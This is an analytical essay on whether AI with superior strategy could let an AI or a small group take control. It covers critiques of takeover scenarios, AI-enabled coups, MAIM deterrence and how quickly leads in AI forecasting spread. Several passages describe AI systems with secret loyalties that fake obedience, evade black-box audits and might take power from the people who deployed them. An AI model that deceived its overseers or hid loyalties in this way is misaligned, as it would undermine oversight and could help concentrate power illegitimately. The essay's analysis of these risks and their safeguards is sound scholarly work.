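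Critics say that takeover scenarios give the AI whatever abilities it needs to win and then present its victory as a finding. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the book offers parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable instead of evidence, and that it makes no predictions anyone could test on weaker systems. The three critics run the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.

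*More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book, also finds that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, notes that Sable has several abilities that the most powerful models lacked at the time, although these could plausibly appear within a few years.

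Bostrom's superpowers are open to the same objection. He reserves the term for abilities that surpass those of everyone else combined, so a system with a strategizing superpower would naturally defeat its opponents. The definition does not show that such a system is possible, or that one could appear before others had time to respond.

One reply is that the scenarios are conditional. Karnofsky openly assumes that AIs want to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could. The answer is useful even if the assumption is false, because someone who thinks AI could never defeat humanity has little reason to examine its goals. But a conditional argument can't support a high probability of takeover until someone separately defends the condition.

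Writing a concrete scenario can also expose gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. *AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next and, by its own account, without a particular ending in mind. It acknowledges that predicting the strategy of a much more capable system is like predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The later scenario with more competitors used the same method and did not end in a takeover. Still, both scenarios come from people with similar views, and a reader can't tell how many equally plausible scenarios they never wrote.

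Sotala answers the complaint about detail by arguing that there are many possible routes. Any single detailed story is unlikely, but five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 23% chance that at least one happens. The routes are not really independent, though, because several would become less likely at once if AI systems turned out to have harmless goals or if superhuman strategy were impossible outside games.

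The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about whether there will be time to learn from failures. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to spend a long time at a middle level of power, like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They think developers could observe and correct problems at that stage, as they have done with successive language models. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to young dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew.

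A middle range helps only if problems with the systems show up during it and people act on them. In *AI 2027*, the researchers find the problem in time, but the committee overrules them because it fears losing the race, which could happen without a superhuman strategist.

The claim that an AI could use strategic skill to gain the resources it lacks is easier to test than the rest of the account. Researchers could give AI agents a small budget in a closed exercise against people who respond to their moves, and measure whether the agents' holdings grow faster than those of human teams with the same budget. The betting and trading experiments came closest to this, and most of the general-purpose models in them lost money.

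## How strategic AI could help a small group seize a state

People who already run a government, an army or a leading AI company have many of the resources that an AI system acting for itself would need to acquire. But they usually lack enough people willing to help them break the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of an established democracy.

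### What the argument assumes

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, including strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. The systems could also control robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that these capabilities were far beyond the AI of 2025. They do not assume that only one developer has such systems, that the country is a democracy, or that the AI does what its users intend. If the plotters' AI only pretended to be loyal, their coup might still succeed, and the AI might later take power from them.

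The paper also predicts that these systems will be numerous. It estimates that the largest AI company could have enough hardware in 2030 for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies.

Extra copies of an AI probably help less with politics than with technology, because additional engineers can work on many designs at once, while additional campaign advisers must all work with the same candidate and electorate. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how large an advantage AI would have over humans in political strategy.

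### Three risk factors

The authors name three conditions that would make a coup easier, and any of them could strengthen the others.

Singular loyalty means AI systems openly obey one person. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or do the job badly. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler who could replace uncooperative people with machines would feel less of that pressure.

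An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the people most likely to arrange this. Developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems a government buys.

Superhuman strategy would matter most if only a few people had access to the most capable systems, because an AI adviser gives nobody an edge if the opposition has the same one. A leader with exclusive access could use the adviser to help get loyal AI systems into government. A secretly loyal adviser could also create exclusive access by giving good advice to the person it serves and bad advice to everyone else.

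### Two families of paths

One way plotters could seize a state is to use military AI to control armed force without persuading soldiers to join them. They could do this if the command structure gives one person too much authority, or if the AI systems are secretly loyal to them. They might also hack the systems or secretly build their own. Most of these routes require a military that has already automated much of its force.

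The other family consists of conventional coups and democratic backsliding. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In backsliding, a head of government gradually removes the checks on their power, and in extreme cases this ends in an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

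AI could make democratic backsliding more likely even if no leader used it to plan anything. Cheap AI labour would let a government watch more people and enforce laws selectively against its opponents. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might also have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, as happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

### What strategy adds

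A strategic AI could advise a small group on how to campaign, which alliances to form, and which steps to take first and when. It could also find weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards. This help matters most in democratic backsliding, where a leader makes many decisions over several years while courts, parties and journalists fight back. A small advantage can add up over those years, whereas a coup that is over in a day leaves no time for this.

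Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might not consider a coup until a powerful AI system points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's aims.

Replacing people with machines would help a small group in a different way from strategic advice. Suppose a plan works only if 20 officials all obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. An excellent adviser who raised each official's chance to 90% would increase that to 12%. Replacing 15 of the officials with obedient machines, without persuading anyone, would increase it to 33%, and replacing all 20 would make obedience certain.

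Davidson similarly thinks loyal military and government systems matter more than strategic advice. He told AXRP that a head of state who got the military's robots to obey them personally could seize power without any "super genius strategy AI", because the plan would be obvious. He thought it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal systems in government and the army. The main exception he gave was an AI system that could quickly invent and build overwhelming weapons, but in that case the leader's power would come mainly from technology rather than strategy. A superhuman adviser would be most obviously useful for helping a leader get loyal systems deployed.

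So strategy looks more like a way to reach the dangerous position than a substitute for it. It matters while soldiers and officials are still human, because someone has to overcome their resistance to being replaced. But AI may not be very good at strategy during that period. Davidson expects strategic planning to develop later than coding and mathematics, which provide automatic feedback. The weak results on open-ended work in *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's tests fit that expectation.

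### Coups as coordination games

The example of the 20 officials treats each decision as independent, but in a real coup people watch one another closely. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to a definition quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects the idea that a coup is mainly a battle won by the stronger side, or a kind of election won by the more popular side.

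A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup suffers a loss L, and one who resists a successful coup suffers a loss M. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is the safer choice when

pM > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + M)

If joining a failed coup is three times as bad as resisting a successful one, the officer joins only if the coup seems more than 75% likely to succeed. The formula does not include the officer's opinion of the government. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, likewise reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

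Officers' expectations can therefore determine whether a coup succeeds, because officers join if they expect it to succeed and stay away if they expect it to fail. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters had little support. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, cancelled an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

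### Why prediction might help, and why it might fail

If expectations decide the winner, an actor who knew what officers believed about one another would have a large advantage. That information is hard to get because officers have good reason to hide their doubts. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that even people on the spot find it hard to judge whether a coup will succeed. An AI system that could read an army's private messages might know more than any participant, though its advantage would come more from intercepting messages than from better reasoning.

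A government can use the same knowledge to notice disloyalty early. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI forecasters could estimate the risk of a coup and that AI advisers could recommend ways to reduce it.

However, a coordination game can be almost impossible to forecast. A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 illustrates why. Imagine 100 officers, one of whom will rebel alone. Another will join once one person has rebelled, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up rebelling. Now suppose the officer who was waiting for one rebel waits for two instead. The rebellion stops after one person. A forecaster who knew 99 officers' intentions exactly but was slightly wrong about the other could predict that all 100 would rebel when only one would.

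The forecast can also change the outcome. Officers might be willing to join a coup only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of success. If they all trust an AI adviser that puts the chance at 80%, they will join and make success more likely. If it puts the chance at 60%, they will stay away and the coup will probably fail. Either forecast would seem to have been right. An army that relies on one adviser is therefore vulnerable to whoever controls that adviser, and Davidson and colleagues include this danger among their scenarios.

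Orbach's criticisms of Singh are another reason for caution. Seven of the eight coups or attempts that Singh studied in detail took place in Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators' claims of wide support lost credibility once officers learned that Hitler had survived. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a rebellion until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush it. In both cases, people's ideology determined what they were willing to believe. In Turkey in 2016, rebels controlled a major television station, but the president still reached the public through a phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

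A strategist who had learned from the Ghanaian cases might have misjudged all three. The outcomes also depended on single events, such as whether a bomb killed its target. As in Payne's simulated crises, knowing how people usually behave may not be enough to predict a coup's outcome, because a coup forces many people into unfamiliar situations at once.

Robots that follow fixed orders would not choose a side based on which side other robots are likely to join. Automating an army would therefore make the outcome of a coup depend more on who wrote the robots' rules and who can command them. The more of its army a state automates, the less a plotter gains from predicting soldiers' behaviour and the more from influencing those rules beforehand. Davidson argues that people now resolve constitutional crises partly through a struggle for power, but that the designers of an automated army would have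 to decide in advance whom it should support, or leave the answer to chance.

### Safeguards for strategic advice

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against every path, and several of them apply directly to AI that gives strategic advice.

| Safeguard | How it would limit strategic misuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | AI systems refuse to help a person or party gain power illegitimately | Harmful requests can resemble ordinary politics |
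| Shared access | Opponents and overseers get equally good advice | One group may have far more computing power |
| Transparency | Outsiders learn what the best systems can do and who uses them | Developers may conceal systems they use internally |
| Oversight | Legislators, courts and boards can question how leaders use AI | Overseers may lack technical expertise |
| Audits | Independent experts look for advisers with secret loyalties | Developers may know more about hiding loyalties than auditors know about finding them |

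Shared access is the safeguard most specific to strategy. Under this proposal, governments and companies should restrict AI that can design weapons, but strategic AI should be public wherever possible. The reasoning is that universal access would do a lot of good and probably no catastrophic harm, with the possible exception of extremely persuasive systems. If developers do not release a strategic AI, the proposal is for them to give many other people, including employees, auditors and legislators from several parties, the same access as a head of state.

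The rules would require AI systems to obey the law and to follow only those orders that fit their institution's official purpose. A government's system would not work for the ruling party, and a company's would not help executives escape their board's control. But planning a legitimate campaign and preparing to dismantle a democracy can involve similar questions, especially if a user spreads them over many conversations. Under the proposal, developers would therefore keep records and review them later, as well as train systems to refuse.

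Someone must also decide what the rules mean in unclear cases. If AI systems followed the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people would have too much power. If the systems deferred completely to a committee, it could stage a coup. If they followed only the text, someone might exploit a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before relying on them.

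Even AI systems that obeyed the law perfectly might have a drawback. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because people illegally broke away from Britain. AI systems that always enforced existing law could block such changes in future. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and said he had not thought much about it.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports early experiments in which auditors who could only question a model rarely detected the secret loyalty deliberately built into it. Checking the training data was much more reliable.

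### Whether leaders would remove the safeguards

The people best placed to stage a coup may also be able to disable the protections against one. *AI Integrity* (2026) observes that senior executives at AI companies face weaker constraints than ordinary employees and can often override security controls. A head of state might cite an emergency to demand an unrestricted AI system.

Davidson and colleagues expect safeguards to reduce the risk even though a determined leader could remove many of them. Some safeguards need another party's consent to change, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. Others would be harder to abandon if they were already familiar and imposed little burden, because a leader could not easily blame them for slowing down work. Davidson and colleagues also think that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act if an easy chance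 arose but would not work for years to create one. Since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support protections now.

The point about opportunists is especially persuasive for strategic advice. If an AI system refuses to suggest a coup, a leader who had not thought of one may never attempt it. The argument from contracts is weaker, because a government can pressure a supplier in many ways. Davidson himself told AXRP that companies might be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without safeguards.

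### Doubts about loyal machines

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier question whether replacing officials with AI would free a ruler from depending on people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) argues that the ruler would come to rely on a small group of engineers whose work the ruler could not evaluate. Those engineers could delay a warning, change what the system reports, or abandon the ruler for a rival at a critical moment. Many autocracies would also have to rent their systems from foreign companies, whose governments could cut off access.

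Officials can resist automation too. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

This objection works well against AI that needs people to maintain it, which is the kind Gunitsky expects for the foreseeable future. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that can also do the engineers' work. If they are right, a ruler could eventually replace the engineers, though the engineers would have their greatest influence just before then.

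Opponents of a coup can use AI as well. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps citizens organise and expose corruption. That is a good reason to doubt that strategic advice alone would be decisive, provided the opposition has access to comparable systems. It is less reassuring if the ruler's advantage comes from an obedient robot army, which a protest movement would not control even with excellent strategic advice.

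*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. It considers AI systems acting on their own, without the legal authority of a president or a general, so its argument applies more to a plot by a company than to one by a head of state. Davidson also sees large technical hurdles for a company. A modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems made by different contractors, and a secret loyalty would have to survive inspection in enough of them. Someone might discover it years later by testing an old copy of the model, a risk that a head of state who openly demands obedience does not face.

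### How likely it is

Davidson told AXRP he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought at least two of the necessary steps had perhaps a 40% chance each, which multiplies to 16%. He added that his estimate should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post also published in Forethought's newsletter, offers a more detailed set of guesses. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading company. Routes involving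 company leaders alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

The two figures measure different things, but Davidson thinks a coup in the United States would make American domination of the world more likely. At present, competing American companies have a reason to sell AI abroad cheaply, and many influential Americans value their country's allies and would not want to dominate them. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners as much as possible or sell them nothing, and could use the country's whole lead in AI to gain control over other states.

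## Whether rivals can catch up, counter or retaliate

Premise 4 is that the lead becomes too large and lasts too long for any coalition of rivals to reverse. A country with the best AI strategist in the world could still lack such a lead, because its rivals might build a similar AI within a year or already have missiles that no plan can stop.

### Size, duration and breakout time

The size of a lead is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment, and its duration is how long rivals need to catch up. Breakout time is how long the leader needs to turn its better systems into a position that rivals cannot undo. A lead is decisive only if the leader can break out before rivals catch up or intervene.

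Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead and needs eight months to win enough contracts, allies and officials to be safe from any challenge. If it starts at once, it has four months to spare. If it first spends five months checking that its system gives good advice, a rival catches up one month before the laboratory finishes. If rivals notice the attempt after three months and can sabotage it within another two, the attempt fails whether or not the laboratory checked its system first.

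A government can start following better strategic advice the day it receives it, whereas a new weapon must first be manufactured. But the advice's full effect would depend on alliances, elections and trade deals, which still take months or years, so an actor that relied on planning alone would probably have a long breakout time.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

A "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. The table shows why a fast takeoff favours a single leader. It assumes that two laboratories improve in exactly the same way, with one three months behind the other.

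| Time in which capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

The lead lasts three months in every row, but its size varies enormously. With yearly doubling, each follower has nearly the same tools as the leader, and a few followers together could outweigh the leader. With weekly doubling, even all the followers together would be far behind.

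Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect something like the bottom row if a country fully automates AI research, even if its rivals were only months behind when it started. A Lawfare commentary argues that the outcome will be closer to the top row, because new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them and AI will spread faster still. It concludes that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards.

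Even in the bottom row, a forecaster would not be 8,000 times as accurate, because no amount of capability removes errors caused by chance. A fast takeoff would help a strategist mainly through the weapons and machines that the same AI could invent.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but be 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI will become able to dominate the world.

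He starts with military history and borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Navies changed even faster, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough for domination in that period, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

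Kokotajlo argues that a project can gain a decisive advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. This is his reply to the usual objection that no single project can innovate that fast. He expects research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, which depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

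In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so it is one year ahead. If the rivals speed up tenfold, they will find those 100 ideas in about five weeks.

The lead needed for domination also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has only a thirtieth of the lead it needs. It had one year out of 30, and now has a tenth of a year out of three. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if its stock of secrets grows faster than everyone else's progress speeds up. That is very hard for a project that makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

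In his review, Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He also imagines such a company taking over its own government through lobbying and activism, so it would never have to fight one. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could.

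Rivals could also join forces to impose sanctions, share intelligence or refuse to trade, none of which requires them to match the leader's research. Kokotajlo reasonably doubts that they could easily pool AI research, because it depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face.

### How quickly AI forecasting spreads

The best public forecasting systems have given their users only a short lead. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast about colds that took five minutes. Hiring a team of human superforecasters to answer the same question would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Almost any government, company or rebel group can afford the AI version.

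A rival that won't pay for a specialised system can wait for general-purpose models to catch up, which takes about six months by Alexander's November estimate. If models keep gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, a six-month lead is roughly 5.4 points. A forecaster with that lead assigns about 5.5% more probability to the actual outcome than its rival does. That advantage is useful to a trader, but a state would struggle to use it to dominate the world within six months.

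Governments with cheap access to the same forecasts may not make equal use of them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that better forecasts will improve public policy much, because people already repeat claims that they could correct by briefly asking a chatbot. A government that follows good forecasts has an edge over one that buys the same forecasts and ignores them. That edge could last much longer than six months, since changing how a bureaucracy makes decisions usually takes years. But the other government could end it at any time by starting to follow the forecasts.

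### Restricted models and chips

Companies have been more careful with models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. For most purposes, the selected organisations therefore had exclusive access to this class of model for about two months.

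OpenAI took a similar approach in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies gave hacking as their reason, not forecasting or planning. But when a laboratory delays releasing a general-purpose model, outsiders must also wait to get strategic advice from it, while the laboratory's own staff may be able to use the model.

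The United States tries to preserve its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

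That would lengthen the American lead considerably. It would matter less for forecasting than for building new models, because running a forecasting system takes far less computing power than training the model behind it. A Chinese ministry with a somewhat older model could still ask it thousands of questions.

### The cryptography discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

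A state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would have the kind of advantage that Nimitz had at Midway. In this case, though, neither company could have kept the discovery to itself for long, because the other found weaknesses at about the same time. This is probably not a coincidence, since laboratories with similar models and the same published research tend to find similar things.

The companies have withheld the exact dates, so the gap between their discoveries could be a few weeks or several months. They have not named the algorithms either, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the findings match. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because a laboratory or spy agency that made such a discovery alone might tell nobody.

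Both companies are American and reported to the same government, so the case reveals little about the gap between the United States and China. The United States may even have gained a temporary lead, since its officials knew about the weaknesses before the public did. Those officials do not expect such leads to last. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which the three US agencies issued on 2 December, describes widespread use of these AI capabilities, including by criminals and adversaries, as inevitable.

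Anthropic and OpenAI may be starting to "go quiet", as Kokotajlo expected leading projects to do. In July 2026 Anthropic published details of attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, including one on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, but the attacks did not affect any systems in use. This time both companies are keeping their methods secret.

Rivals can remove this advantage without making the discovery themselves or knowing how the attack works, as long as they can stop using what it targets. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, and any other organisation can do the same.

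### Nuclear retaliation

A state that wants to dominate the world must also deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. A second-strike force is one that can survive a surprise attack and hit back, typically with missiles on submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos.

If a rival has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent 98% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 50 only about 36% of the time, and on average one launcher survives. Better planning can improve the timing of the attack and the choice of weapons. But finding a submarine mostly takes sensors, and its commander can randomise its route. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Their examples are missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, which are new technologies.

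A strategist might help in another way, by predicting that the enemy's leaders would not retaliate. An attack makes sense only if

gain > q × loss

where q is the chance of retaliation. If losing several cities would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, q must be below 1%. To confirm from experience that the risk was below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, someone would need about 300 comparable attacks without a single retaliation. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power.

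A cautious leader would therefore not rely on such a forecast to launch an attack, even if the system had an outstanding record of predicting elections and wars. A less cautious leader might, so a good forecasting record could make nuclear war more likely without making anyone dominant.

Nuclear weapons protect a state less well against gradual losses. A better strategist might win over the state's allies, its suppliers and some of its politicians one at a time, without giving it a good reason to threaten nuclear war. Superior planning would be most useful against a nuclear power in this kind of gradual campaign. But the state would still have its missiles, and it could threaten to use them if the strategist tried to disarm it or take over its government.

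### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, no rival could match the American bomb or retaliate in kind. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

The lead was very large in one respect, but the breakout time may have been longer than four years. The United States had few bombs at first and would have had to defeat or occupy an enormous country with a large army. Its leaders also had moral and political reasons not to start another war. A single case cannot establish which of these obstacles mattered most, but a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world did not automatically lead to domination.

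American officials also misjudged how long the lead would last. In mid-1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. With a better forecast, the government would have had warning that its monopoly was about to end. That would not necessarily have made the period safer, because it might also have strengthened the case for attacking the Soviet Union before then.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

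Rivals who expect a competitor to gain a decisive lead may act before it does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

States would watch one another's AI projects for signs that someone had crossed a red line. Hendrycks' example is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. A rival that saw this would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop.

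The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, however, rivals act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could do this because training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

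### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that ignored it and was sabotaged would lose only the AI project it would have given up by complying.

Let G be the value of winning the race, s the chance that sabotage succeeds, and K any further loss that the sabotaged state suffers. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, the state gains by continuing whenever

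(1 − s)G > sK

If K is zero, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If K is as large as G, sabotage deters the state once it has more than a 50% chance of success. If G is ten times K, the chance must exceed about 91%. Since the prize here is supposedly the whole world, the threat will deter the state only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed or would be extremely painful.

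*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that sabotage is unlikely to be so reliable. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. If sabotage is unreliable, states might have to threaten much broader attacks, which would increase the risk of war. MIRI prefers red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres.

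For premise 4, however, a delay may be enough. A six-month lead disappears if sabotage delays the leader by seven months and doesn't delay the follower. The leader can also sabotage its followers, so its lead shrinks only if they delay it more than it delays them. If several states each feared the leader, they would have an advantage in this exchange.

The threat of sabotage also depends on what governments believe. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that rivals might not notice a dangerous project, grasp its importance, or dare to attack it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would do enough to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack.

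Security is another difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage them. Even if states managed this, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the arrangement to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

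Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

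Other proposals try to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader, and its resilience also makes the leader's advantage less decisive.

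### Whether rivals would notice better advice

MAIM works only against a project that rivals can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies who count chips and data centres may miss progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a powerful model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. The United States might also wrongly conclude that China was trying to build superintelligence if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

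A secret strategic adviser would be harder still to spot. At $8 each, 1,000 forecasts a day would cost about $2.9 million a year, a trivial sum for a state. They could run in an ordinary data centre alongside other work. A rival might notice the much larger effort needed to train the underlying model, but that model could have many civilian uses, and its owner could add the strategic tools afterwards. Hendrycks's suggested red line, automated AI research, would not cover a government that only used an existing model to plan its diplomacy.

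Rivals might instead notice that the state kept winning. Suppose two states have many evenly matched disputes over trade, territory and influence, and the better adviser raises one side's share of wins from 50% to 55%. The other side would need about 380 disputes to have an even chance of distinguishing this record from luck by the usual statistical standard. If the share rose to 70%, it would need only about 24. A small advantage can therefore go unnoticed for decades, but one large enough to change the balance of power quickly would soon attract attention.

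A state that keeps losing to a rival with better strategic advice might blame a spy, a broken cipher or its own diplomats. Even if it suspected an AI system, it would have no obvious target, because the system could run in many places and its owner could keep copies. Sabotage is therefore a poor response. Buying a comparable system, forming a coalition or refusing to negotiate would be more practical, and a state can do all of these without knowing exactly why it is losing.

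An actor could try to avoid these responses by deliberately winning less often or spreading its gains among many small disputes. But this would lengthen its breakout time while the models available to its rivals kept improving.
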